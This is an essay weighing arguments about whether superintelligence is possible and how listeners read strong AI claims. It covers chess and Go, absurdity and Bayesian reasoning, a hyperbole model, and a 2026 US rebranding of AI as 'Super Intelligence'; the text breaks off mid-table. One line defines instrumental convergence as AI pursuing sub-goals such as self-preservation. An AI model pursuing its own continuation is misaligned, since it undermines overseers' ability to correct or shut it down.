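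Kelly's main argument is that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, so nobody can rank squirrels, octopuses and people on a single scale, and he concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. However, most people readily call themselves smarter than squirrels despite the acorns. One mind can be better than another on nearly every dimension that anyone cares about, and superintelligence requires no more than that.

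He also argues that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't match specialised ones. That is true when resources are fixed, just as no van can beat both a racing car and a lorry at what each does best. But a general AI would only have to beat people, not match the best specialised machines. It could also have far more resources than a human brain, or run specialised programs when it needed them.

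The AI researcher François Chollet objects that intelligence doesn't belong to a brain alone. *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the summary of his 2017 essay, which says that "our environment, not our brain" is currently the bottleneck and that most human intelligence is in our civilisation. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology.

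Kelly says nobody can find out how cells age by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard, because someone also has to do the experiments. This is a good argument against expecting a very intelligent machine to solve everything quickly, but it doesn't show that there is a limit to what AI could eventually do. People went from stone tools to spacecraft with much the same brains, by accumulating tools and knowledge, and AI systems could continue from where people are now.

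Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) gives the example of someone in 1517 who sees the design of an air conditioner. That person couldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. The reply was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

The same reply deals with Chollet's claim that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats random guessing across *all possible* problems. Yudkowsky answers that the real world contains patterns, and that some methods find many more of them than others. Take a program that predicts coin flips by always giving heads a probability of 73%. It is perfect for one biased coin and bad for most others. A rule known as Laplace's rule of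 succession learns from the flips instead. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, it gives

$$P(\text{heads next})=\frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

so after 150 heads and 75 tails it says 151/227, or about 67%. Within a few hundred flips it does almost as well as the first program on the 73% coin, and it can also learn any other bias. A person is more general still. If the flips go heads, tails, tails over and over, a person soon predicts every one, while Laplace's rule only settles on one third.

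Nothing in this sequence suggests that people are the last step. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) question whether humans are truly general in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, but even if humans aren't, a machine could be more general than they are. The coins do show how a ceiling can arise. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time and has no other pattern, a superintelligence can do no better than a child who has been told the bias and guesses heads every time, which is right on 73% of flips.

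Chollet has since suggested that people are close to a ceiling more generally. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he rejects talk of an AI with "10,000 IQ". He regards intelligence as a conversion ratio, which Towell explains as how efficiently a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. Such a ratio has a maximum, and Chollet compares approaching it to making a ball rounder, where further improvement hardly matters once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. He grants that machines will be faster and remember more, but thinks people can get most of these advantages from tools.

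Towell agrees about the IQ figure but not about the tools. He argues that people can think about only around seven items at once, so someone who writes 500 variables in a notebook still has to relate them a few at a time. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, handles thousands of interacting parts at once. But it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment, so it doesn't show that machines learn more efficiently from experience than people do. Even if Chollet is right that people are near the limit of how efficiently anything can learn, the end-state claim could still be true, because a machine that learned less efficiently but from a million times as much experience might far exceed people.

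### What chess and Go programs show

Chess offers a clear example of skill far above the human level. The highest rating anyone has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. The best programs have ratings of around 3,600 on lists that compare programs with one another. The two kinds of rating aren't strictly comparable, but taken at face value, a gap of 700 points gives Carlsen an expected score of

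$$\frac{1}{1+10^{700/400}}\approx 1.7\%$$

or less than two points from a hundred games, with half a point for each draw.

When a strong chess program plays a person, spectators can be almost certain that the program will win without being able to guess its next move. If they could always guess its moves, they would play as well as it does. People would be in the same position if a superintelligence existed, so the fact that they can't picture what it would do isn't evidence that it can't exist.

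Yudkowsky points out that people learn Go from a vast record of past games and from stronger players, which resembles Chollet's picture of intelligence stored in a civilisation. Yet AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, started with only the rules and became far better than any human after three days of playing against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

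It could do this because Go is so easy for a computer to practise. The rules are exact, a computer can play millions of games in a few days, and the result of each game is always clear. A scientist studying a disease has none of these advantages. Even in games, a machine may need an enormous amount of practice. According to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 needed 45,000 years of playing time, while professionals spend fewer than ten years learning the game. Human players could beat the program within days of practising against it. The notes, which discuss a 2019 paper by Chollet, also describe as "sort of true" the criticism that AlphaGo and AlphaZero haven't been useful outside board games.

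A system can be far better than humans on average and still have weaknesses. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. Almost any professional Go player would have noticed what he was doing.

Games don't settle how wide the range of human ability is. If the gap between a weak player and a champion is tiny, machines should cross it quickly. In chess they took thirty years, from MIT's Mac Hack, which played in amateur tournaments in 1967, to IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. But AlphaGo went from beating the European Go champion to beating Lee Sedol in only five months. In noughts and crosses, a machine can't do better than a careful human, because any careful player can force a draw. Someone who expects superintelligence must think that most important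 fields are more like chess than noughts and crosses, and that machines can get enough practice in those fields.

### Calling something absurd

When people have no scale to measure a claim against and no close example, they often judge it by whether it sounds absurd. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (2007), Yudkowsky suggested that this habit may be the reverse of the representativeness heuristic, so that people consider an event less likely the less it resembles what they think of as typical. This usually works. For example, someone who rejects every report of an object falling upwards will be wrong only about things like helium balloons.

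He thinks the habit becomes a bias when a person goes by appearances despite having abstract evidence against them, such as a calculation from the underlying laws showing that the balloon will rise. The habit also fails when appearances change too much over the period in question. He argues that the future usually is absurd by the standards of fifty years earlier, even though it obeys the same physical laws. In 1913, for example, the authorities accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud for telling investors that it would be possible to send a human voice across the Atlantic "before many years".

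Yudkowsky goes further and says that people who called predictions absurd over the last few centuries would have done better to say "I don't know". A commenter replied that this relies on a self-selected sample, because we remember the absurd predictions that came true and forget the far more numerous ones that didn't. The commenter recalled a list of predictions from 1900, perhaps half of which had turned out right or nearly right.

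Whether Yudkowsky is right depends on how low a probability people mean by "absurd". A standard way to score forecasts is to penalize each one by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Someone who says "I don't know" and gives every prediction 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 each time. Someone who gives every absurd-sounding prediction 1% gets a higher average penalty only if more than about 15% of them come true. If "absurd" means one in a million, that threshold falls to about 5%. The feeling of absurdity can therefore be useful evidence if people take it as a reason to assign a low probability, but not one close to zero.

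No one can entirely avoid rejecting claims because they seem absurd. The blogger Scott Alexander defends the practice in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, after a reader criticised him for mocking Saudi Arabia's plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland. Even if he had calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would have been assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. To defend that, he would have had to assume that they aren't hiding some amazing construction technology. However far he took the argument, he would eventually reject something only because it seemed absurd.

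When writing an argument, Alexander would stop justifying his claims at the first point that both sides accept. Someone arguing with people who expect superintelligence therefore can't stop at "that's absurd", because the two sides disagree about whether it is. For people thinking alone, he suggests checking how often the things they call nearly impossible actually happen, and asking why a claim came up in the first place. If someone wonders for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, the idea deserves no further thought, but a claim that serious people defend deserves at least an explanation of why they would defend it if it were false.

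Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis but lists Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell, both important figures in the history of AI, among its defenders. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares talks about the dangers of superintelligence to a lecture on fences for cloned tyrannosaurs, which he says an audience of bioethicists would laugh at. A commenter replied that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a tyrannosaur, and many of them expected to succeed, someone should be giving talks about fences.

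### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". David Hume had similarly argued in 1748 that nobody should believe a report of a miracle unless its being false would be even more miraculous. By Bayes' rule, if an event has a prior probability of one in a thousand, a report makes it more likely than not only if the report is more than 999 times as likely when the event is real as when it isn't.

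An extraordinary claim has a low prior probability, but several modest pieces of evidence can support it as well as a single astonishing discovery can. If four independent pieces of evidence are each 10 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, together they are 10,000 times as likely, which would raise a prior of one in a thousand to 91%. However, test results for AI systems are rarely independent, since several good results may all come from one improvement in training.

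The saying doesn't specify how low the prior should be. Thorstad argues for a low prior because growth rarely lasts through many orders of magnitude. But human brains already show that ordinary matter can produce human-level intelligence, and Cegłowski's cheetah is a reason to doubt that evolution reached the maximum. These points support only the possibility of superintelligence, and a person can accept that possibility and still think that nobody will manage to build one.

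Hume described an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, because he had never seen water freeze and needed very strong testimony. But Hume added that frost was not *contrary* to the prince's experience, because watching water stay liquid in a warm climate told him little about colder ones. People have likewise never met a mind far above their own, but until recently nobody was in a position to build one, so their experience doesn't count heavily against the possibility of one. Experience does count heavily against perpetual motion machines, because countless experiments confirm that energy is conserved.

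### Resemblance to religion and science fiction

Many people dismiss superintelligence because it reminds them of religion. Kelly calls it "more akin to a religious belief", and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeats Cegłowski's descriptions of it as "Religion 2.0" and a "nerd Apocalypse" that promises immortality and a God people build themselves.

Cegłowski defends this kind of dismissal with a story. Visitors in funny robes come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour their arguments seem irrefutable. A listener who takes what he calls the inside view should accept them, but one who takes the outside view notices the robes, the remote compound and the visitors' habit of speaking in unison, and concludes that this is a cult. He adds that he is easily persuaded himself, and that late-night radio shows used to convince him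 that a UFO was about to abduct him.

A claim's resemblance to religion is evidence against it only if false claims show that resemblance more often than true ones. Any description of a mind far more powerful than ours will sound a little like a description of a god, whether or not such a mind is possible, so this likeness alone is almost no evidence either way. A promise that believers will personally live forever is a better reason for doubt, because the claim about the end state doesn't require it and it gives people a reason to want the story to be true.

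People have predicted the end of the world many times, and evidently find such predictions attractive. Claims about superintelligence resemble these predictions, so we might expect some intelligent people to become convinced of them even if superintelligence were impossible. Their conviction is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a less exciting prediction, though the resemblance doesn't weaken evidence from measurements or calculations.

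Novelists choose events that are exciting, not probable, so appearing in science fiction adds nothing to a claim's credibility and takes little away. H. G. Wells, for example, described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one.

Cegłowski's talk begins with a fear from before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, that the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire by making nitrogen nuclei fuse. Although the idea sounded like science fiction, physicists at Los Alamos calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself and found a satisfactory margin of safety. As Cegłowski says, they could trust the result because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has equally reliable laws for self-improving AI, which leaves people more room to judge claims about it by what they sound like, but doesn't make those judgements any more accurate.

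### Reasoning backwards from the conclusion

A person who finds the conclusion incredible can also use it against the argument: superintelligence is absurd, so one of the premises must be false. This form of reasoning is valid, and the philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much doubt about the premises it requires. In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The improbability of the conclusion $C$ therefore can't exceed the sum of the improbabilities of the premises $A_1,\ldots,A_n$:

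$$P(\neg C)\;\le\;P(\neg A_1)+P(\neg A_2)+\cdots+P(\neg A_n)$$

Take a short argument for superintelligence:

1. AI systems will become as good at AI research as the best people.
2. If they do, they will improve AI through many generations.
3. If they improve AI through many generations, the result will far exceed the best people.

If a valid argument has three premises, each with a probability of 90%, its conclusion has a probability of at least 70%. This bound holds whether or not the premises are independent, but it is useful only for short arguments with highly probable premises. If each of the five steps in Good's argument has a probability of 80%, the lower bound is zero.

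Someone who gives all three premises 90% but gives superintelligence only 10% is contradicting themselves if the argument is valid. To keep the 10%, they could lower all three premises to 70%, or leave two at 90% and lower the other to 30%. They could also look for a missing premise. The third premise leaves open what the resulting AI would far exceed people at. They may have accepted it while thinking of AI research, but superintelligence means far exceeding people in nearly every field. The argument is therefore valid only with a fourth premise, that such skill at AI research would carry over to nearly everything else. If they give that premise 20%, all four numbers are consistent with a 10% chance of superintelligence.

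If someone finds the premises of a valid argument likely but its conclusion absurd, they should revise at least one of those judgments, but logic alone doesn't determine which. People rightly reject a proof that 1 equals 2 before finding the line that divides by zero, because they have much better evidence that 1 doesn't equal 2 than that every line is correct. An engineer can likewise reject a perpetual motion machine without examining its gears. In both cases, there is strong, independent evidence against the conclusion. A feeling that superintelligence is absurd is much weaker evidence, so people should usually revise it at least partly when the premises are well supported.

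The premises may also be less well supported than they seem. Suppose Cegłowski's persuadable listener finds 90% of true arguments convincing, but also 60% of false ones. The listener is then only 1.5 times as likely to be convinced by a true argument as by a false one, so being convinced should raise a 10% belief in superintelligence to about 14%. Such a listener can reasonably stay doubtful after losing the debate. But if the premises seemed 90% likely only because someone argued for them well, the listener should lower those probabilities too.

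Working backwards becomes evasion when a person lowers a premise only for this one argument. Someone who expects AI to replace most programmers and scientists but, once superintelligence comes up, gives it a 30% chance of matching the best AI researchers should be able to explain what makes AI research different. A sincere 30% also implies that progress in automating research will probably stall, and the person should be willing to say what would count as evidence that it hasn't.

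Newport names the self-improvement loop as a weak step. He calls it a "sleight-of-hand" because nobody knows how to make present AI systems build cutting-edge new ones by themselves, and he says that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond simple demonstrations. That description is now out of date, given Anthropic's report that Claude leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. Newport could fairly reply that people still do the rest, but a reader who doubted the loop because coding models were weak should now be less doubtful. If that reader stays at 10% and only changes the reason, the original reason was probably never the source of the doubt.

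## When a strong claim is taken literally and when as exaggeration

People can find the end-state claim absurd only if they take it literally. When a friend says she waited a million years for a table, nobody disputes the figure, because everyone understands she means that the wait annoyed her. Someone who hears that an AI system "will be smarter than all of humanity together" may likewise conclude that the speaker is excited or frightened, and never consider whether the sentence is true.

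### How a listener recognises hyperbole

In hyperbole, a speaker conveys an attitude by saying something too strong to be meant literally. Kao, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Nonliteral understanding of number words*, built a mathematical model of how people recognise hyperbole and tested it on prices. In a typical scene, a friend asks Bob whether his new electric kettle was expensive, and Bob answers, "It cost 10,000 dollars." The friend will guess that the kettle cost far less and that Bob thinks he paid too much.

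Let $s$ be the real price and $u$ the price Bob states. Let $a$ be 1 if Bob thinks the kettle was too expensive and 0 if he doesn't. The model starts with an imaginary listener who takes everything at face value:

$$L_0(s,a\mid u)=\begin{cases}P(a\mid s)&\text{if }s=u\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$P(a\mid s)$ is the probability that someone who paid $s$ has the attitude $a$. This literal listener believes that the kettle cost 10,000 dollars and that Bob is unhappy about it, since almost anyone who paid that much would be.

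Next comes a speaker who chooses words with the literal listener in mind. The speaker has a goal $g$, which may be to convey the price, the feeling or both:

$$S_1(u\mid s,a,g)\;\propto\;L_0\big(g(s,a)\mid u\big)\times e^{-C(u)}$$

Here $g(s,a)$ is the part of the truth that the speaker wants to convey, $C(u)$ is the effort of saying $u$, and $\propto$ means "is proportional to". If Bob wants to convey only that he overpaid, "10,000 dollars" works very well because it leaves the literal listener almost certain that he is unhappy. That listener also gets the price wrong, but this doesn't matter for Bob's goal.

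The real listener knows that speakers do this, and works backwards from the words to the price, the feeling and the goal:

$$L_1(s,a\mid u)\;\propto\;\sum_g P(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,P(g)\,S_1(u\mid s,a,g)$$

$P(s)$ is the probability, before Bob speaks, that a kettle costs $s$, and $P(g)$ is the probability that he has goal $g$. Kettles practically never cost 10,000 dollars, so Bob is much more likely to be expressing a feeling than reporting the price.

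The background knowledge came from two groups of 30 people. One group rated how likely a kettle, a watch and a laptop were to cost each of ten amounts between about 50 and 10,000 dollars, and the other rated how likely a buyer was to think each price too high. In the main experiment, 120 people in the United States each read 15 scenes like Bob's and rated how likely the item was to have cost each amount. The less likely a stated price was for the item, the more people treated it as an exaggeration. For example, saying that a kettle cost a thousand dollars sounds like a complaint about the price, whereas a laptop could easily cost that much.

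The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.968 with people's average answers, where 1 would be a perfect match. Kao and colleagues adjusted two parameters to fit these same answers, so the correlation makes the model look somewhat better than it is. A simpler version with no uncertainty about Bob's goal wrongly interpreted "1,000 dollars" literally, and another that treated all prices as equally common couldn't distinguish kettles from laptops.

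A second experiment, with 160 people, separately tested how people infer the speaker's feeling. Participants learned what Bob had paid and what he said he had paid, then rated how likely he was to think the item was too expensive. At the same real price, they rated this as more likely when he overstated what he had paid. The model matched these ratings less closely, with a correlation of 0.775, partly because the ratings were noisy.

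### Two listeners and one sentence about AI

Kao and colleagues studied prices, so applying their model to AI forecasts is an untested inference. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a speaker says, "This system will be smarter than all of humanity together." The speaker either expects that or expects only a very good system, and could have said "This system will be very good" with the same effort. Suppose also that 90% of speakers who expect the extreme outcome have strong feelings about it, whether enthusiasm or alarm, compared with 30% of those who expect a very good system. The speaker is equally likely to want to convey the expectation or the feeling.

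A speaker who wants to convey the expectation uses the strong sentence only if it is what they expect. A speaker who wants to convey strong feelings compares the two sentences. The strong one would make a literal listener 90% sure of those feelings and the mild one 30% sure, so by the speaker's formula they choose the strong one 0.9/(0.9+0.3) = 75% of the time, whatever they expect. A speaker who wants to convey a *lack* of strong feelings chooses it 0.1/(0.1+0.7) = 12.5% of the time. The probability of hearing the strong sentence is therefore

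$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.125)\approx 0.84$$

from someone who expects the extreme outcome, and

$$\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(0.3\times0.75+0.7\times0.125)\approx 0.16$$

from someone who doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 5.4.

A listener who thought beforehand that one such speaker in a thousand expects this outcome now gives a 0.5% chance that the speaker means the sentence literally, but raises the probability that the speaker has strong feelings from 30% to 72%. A listener who started at one in five gives a 57% chance that the speaker means it literally. Both reason in the same way, but the first hears enthusiasm or alarm and the second hears a forecast because they started with different beliefs about such speakers.

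This example differs from the kettle because a forecaster may sincerely expect something that will never happen, whereas Bob knows what he paid and can't honestly report a price that is impossible for a kettle. So the listener's prior should be the probability that *the speaker expects* such a machine, which can be high even if the machine itself is very unlikely. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher thought vastly better machines were more likely than not within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. "All of humanity together" is a stronger claim, but it would still be wrong to assume that researchers never mean such claims literally.

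Mistaking a literal claim for exaggeration could explain some of the doubt about superintelligence. Suppose a researcher says that AI now writes much of the code for the next AI, and that this process will end with something smarter than all of humanity together. A listener may take the first claim literally, because it isn't surprising, and the second as exaggeration. The listener could then come away believing that they agree with the researcher, having accepted the first claim without ever considering whether the second is true.

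Kao and colleagues chose prices partly because number words have exact literal meanings. "Smarter than all of humanity together" has no such meaning, because nobody has a scale for adding up everyone's intelligence. A listener who can't work out what would make the sentence true may understand only the speaker's attitude.

Doubters who call such a sentence "hype" don't always mean hyperbole. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* distinguishes honest hyperbole, in which the speaker says something false to make a truth clearer, from dishonest hyperbole, in which the thing emphasised need not be true. The friend at the restaurant is using honest hyperbole, since she expects nobody to take the million years literally. A company that wants investors to believe its exaggeration is not using honest hyperbole, and a speaker who sincerely expects superintelligence but turns out to be wrong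 has not exaggerated at all. Only in the friend's case can a listener ignore the literal meaning without checking it.

### What shifts the reading

In the model, the setting matters because it changes how likely the speaker is to want to convey a feeling. The table shows the probability that the speaker means the sentence literally, assuming the chance of wanting to convey a feeling is 90% for an advertisement, 50% for an interview and 5% for a technical report. The other numbers are the same as in the example.

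| Setting | Listener who starts at 1 in 1,000 | Listener who starts at 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 0.3% | 39% |
| Interview | 0.5% | 57% |
| Technical report | 6% | 94% |

The setting of a strong claim makes a large difference to a listener who starts out thinking that one in five people hold such views. But a listener who thinks hardly anybody holds them will still suspect exaggeration, even in a technical report. Readers also often see a sentence from a report outside its original setting, in a headline or a social media post, where exaggeration is normal.

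Definitions help people take a strong claim literally because they make clear which fact the speaker is asserting. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, defined artificial general intelligence as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. A respondent might think such AI impossible but could hardly mistake a claim about it for an expression of excitement. Undefined technical terms help less, even among specialists. Only 21% of these experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

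People are more likely to take a claim literally if its numbers are specific. In the price experiments, people interpreted round numbers more loosely than precise ones, so "1,000 dollars" could mean roughly a thousand, but "1,001 dollars" probably meant 1,001. The claim that an AI is "a thousand times smarter than us" uses a round number on an undefined scale, so it sounds like exaggeration. "It will finish in a day a software project that takes an expert a month" is just as bold, but listeners can check it. Precise numbers can also mislead, since a speaker can invent them as easily as round ones.

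A listener who takes a claim literally still has to decide how much the speaker is claiming. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals*, use a model of the same kind to explain how people understand "more than $n$". They argue that a listener's interpretation of the phrase depends strongly on which quantities the listener knows to be likely. If someone says more than a hundred guests came to a wedding, few people imagine ten thousand. "Smarter than any human" has a similar form. A listener who has never heard of anything much smarter than a human may picture a machine slightly better than Einstein, then sincerely agree with a speaker who meant something far beyond that.

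A date usually makes a statement sound like a forecast, because it sets a time when the statement could turn out false. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in 2024 that superintelligence could arrive "in a few thousand days", according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*. If "a few thousand" means between 2,000 and 5,000, he meant roughly 2030 to 2038. But people normally measure such periods in years. Under the model, an unusual choice of words suggests an additional goal, so listeners may guess that he wanted the date to feel close. His phrase can therefore be both a real forecast and rhetoric.

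Hedges also tend to signal a literal meaning. Someone exaggerating the wait for a table wouldn't normally say it took "perhaps 800,000 years, though possibly longer". In October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the field had not yet reached self-improving AI but had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". By ruling out the stronger description, he made it clear that he meant the weaker one literally. But a hedge also weakens a claim. Someone who says that superintelligence "could" arrive has said very little unless they add how likely they think it is.

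### Intense language and experiments on messages about AI

Words such as "very", "really" and "amazingly" add emphasis but no facts. *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language* reports that when researchers asked hundreds of English speakers what hyperbole was for, the most common answer was to clarify, followed by to emphasise. In the example above, suppose an interviewee describes "an absolutely staggering, truly godlike intelligence". Suppose also that this wording raises, from 50% to 90%, the listener's probability that the interviewee mainly wants to convey a feeling. For the listener who starts at one in five, the probability that the interviewee means the claim literally then falls from 57% to 39%.

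Calm wording can also make a warning less credible, because people expect anyone who sincerely believes in an enormous danger to sound worried. Whether calm or alarmed wording is more credible probably depends on the audience. The price experiments don't settle this, because Kao and colleagues asked what Bob meant, not how credible he seemed. They also studied only complaints, because earlier research had found that people use hyperbole more often to express negative attitudes than positive ones. If the same is true of claims about AI, listeners may be more likely to hear exaggeration in a warning about superintelligence than in a promise of it.

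To find out what effect a wording has, researchers have to change it and keep the rest of the message the same. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) does this with language that describes AI in human terms. Participants answer questions about AI, read a briefing packet on its risks, and answer again. The study randomly assigns each participant a packet about either a large language model or a recommendation system, written with or without human terms. If the groups' opinions change by different amounts, random assignment lets the researchers attribute the difference to the packets rather than to differences between the people who read them.

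*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) studies a more natural situation, a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Audience members were surveyed before and after the event about how likely an existential catastrophe from AI was, how confident they were, and how much priority it deserved. The paper also compares people who knew the subject well with people who didn't. The surveys show how this audience responded to an hour of argument, but everyone heard the same talk, so any change could have come from the arguments, the speaker, the discussion or the wording. People who go to such a talk may also be more open to the subject than others.

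Neither design isolates the effect of the word "superintelligence". A study could do this by giving everyone the same description of a future machine and varying only whether the text called it "superintelligence", "very advanced AI" or gave it no label. It should then ask readers how likely it is that the writer really expects this machine, and how likely the machine is to exist. If the label lowered only the first answer, readers would be treating it as exaggeration. If it lowered only the second, they would be taking it literally and finding it less believable. A survey that asked only the second question couldn't distinguish these reactions. The answer format would also affect the results.

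### From technical term to official label

Academics have used "superintelligence" since the 1990s for machines that don't yet exist. The Greek news report *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία* (Reporter.gr) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 definition to point out that the term was already in use when the American government adopted it.

Companies began to use the word "superintelligence" for their own plans. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In such names the word keeps its old meaning but refers to a goal. A person can work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, or use its products, without expecting superintelligence soon. People who see the name may well treat it like any other brand.

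The American government changed the meaning of "super intelligence" by adopting it as a new name for AI. President Donald Trump announced the change on 22 September 2026, the day he spoke at the United Nations. He had complained in July 2025 that he couldn't stand the word "artificial", and The New Republic's *Trump Explains His Main Issue With AI—and It’s Nuts* quotes him as calling the technology "pure genius". The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that Beijing said on 26 September that it respected the American wording, without saying it would use the term.

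On 29 September Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times printed the full text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. According to the order, today's systems "far exceed" what people envisioned when they coined the older term. But it defines "Super Intelligence" exactly as American law already defines artificial intelligence. The definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including programs that recommend films.

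In the hyperbole model's terms, the order changes the attitude but not the facts. According to the order, the new name better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Hindustan Times describes the order's aim as improving public perceptions of AI. Experts in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) doubted that it would succeed.

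The legal meaning could still change. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress can enact. The new definition could be broader or narrower than the present one.

Meanwhile, both meanings are in use. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) mentions that Senator Bernie Sanders and a colleague proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Someone who knows only the official label could think that Sanders wants to ban chatbots. In print, the capital letters and the space in the government's term may help readers tell the two apart, but in speech they sound the same. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes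 Trump calling the present technology "super" and reports a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence is coming soon.

### Whether wide use makes the claim more believable

The new label "Super Intelligence" may have confused some businesses about whether they use AI. The Census Bureau regularly surveys American businesses about their AI use, and its questionnaire now uses the new label, with a note that the technology was formerly called AI. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 13.9% of businesses answered "do not know" between 19 October and 1 November 2026, up from 9.6% in the previous survey. The share answering "no" fell from 65.8% to 61.9%, while the share answering "yes" hardly changed.

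That pattern would make sense if some businesses without AI had begun to wonder whether the grander name covered something they do use. But this wasn't an experiment. It isn't clear from the published data exactly when the wording changed, and nobody has shown that the change caused the rise.

Seeing the term "Super Intelligence" often could make people more or less likely to believe the end-state claim. Familiar words are less likely to trigger the absurdity heuristic, so someone who sees the term on government forms every week may stop associating it with science fiction. But if they picture a chatbot when they see it, they have only become comfortable with chatbots. They may readily agree that superintelligence is coming, or is already here, and still have no opinion about the end-state claim.

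The word "superintelligence" becomes weaker evidence when companies also use it for ordinary models. Suppose a company would announce that it had built superintelligence 90% of the time if it had a machine far beyond people, and 1% of the time if it had only an ordinary new model. The announcement would then have a likelihood ratio of 90. If half of the companies with an ordinary new model started using the word, the ratio would drop to 1.8, and listeners would be right to take little notice. Political pressure can weaken the evidence further. According to Arnold & Porter, Trump posted in October 2026 that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". If someone changes their wording for that reason, the change isn't evidence of what they expect machines to do.

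The official usage has not spread widely so far. IBTimes UK cites a Washington Post analysis that found only about one in twelve online posts about AI by Republican politicians used the new name. In several hours of panel discussions at the Federal Reserve, participants said "AI" 141 times and "SI" or "super intelligence" 25 times. If that continues, specialists may largely keep the older meaning among themselves, but they can no longer assume that a general audience shares it.

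The order's definition creates a more immediate problem for pollsters, because under it the correct answer to "Does superintelligence already exist?" is yes. About 6% of researchers said yes in a Cybernews survey from October 2026, and given the date, a few of them may have had the government's meaning in mind. A poll that uses the word without defining it could now show growing belief in superintelligence even if nobody had changed their mind about the end state. Describing the machine instead of using the word would be safer, for example as one that makes better scientific discoveries, writes better laws and runs companies better than today's best people in those fields.

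## How the speaker's interests and reliability change belief

Most people can't check whether a self-improvement loop would end in superintelligence. They hear the claim from someone else, often someone who works for an AI company, and have to decide how much weight to give it. That depends on how much more likely the speaker is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false.

Suppose a listener gives superintelligence within twenty years a probability of 1%. One speaker would predict it with a probability of 0.5 if it were coming and 0.01 if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, hearing the prediction raises the listener's belief to

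$$\frac{0.01\times0.5}{0.01\times0.5+0.99\times0.01}\approx 34\%$$

Another speaker sells AI and would predict superintelligence with a probability of 0.25 even if it weren't coming. Replacing the earlier speaker's 0.01 with 0.25 gives a belief of only 2%. This speaker doesn't have to be lying, because a prediction from a founder who sincerely expects superintelligence whatever the evidence would be just as uninformative.

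### How a claim changes trust in its speaker

Listeners rarely know how reliable a speaker is, so they judge it partly by what the speaker says. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a model in which the listener judges the truth of the claim and the reliability of the speaker together. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* that a reliable source in this model always reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives reports that don't depend on the truth, like tosses of a coin that may be biased.

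Suppose a listener is 80% sure that a speaker is reliable, and thinks an unreliable speaker would predict superintelligence 10% of the time, whether or not the prediction is true. The table gives the probability of each way the listener could hear the prediction.

| | Superintelligence is coming | It isn't coming |
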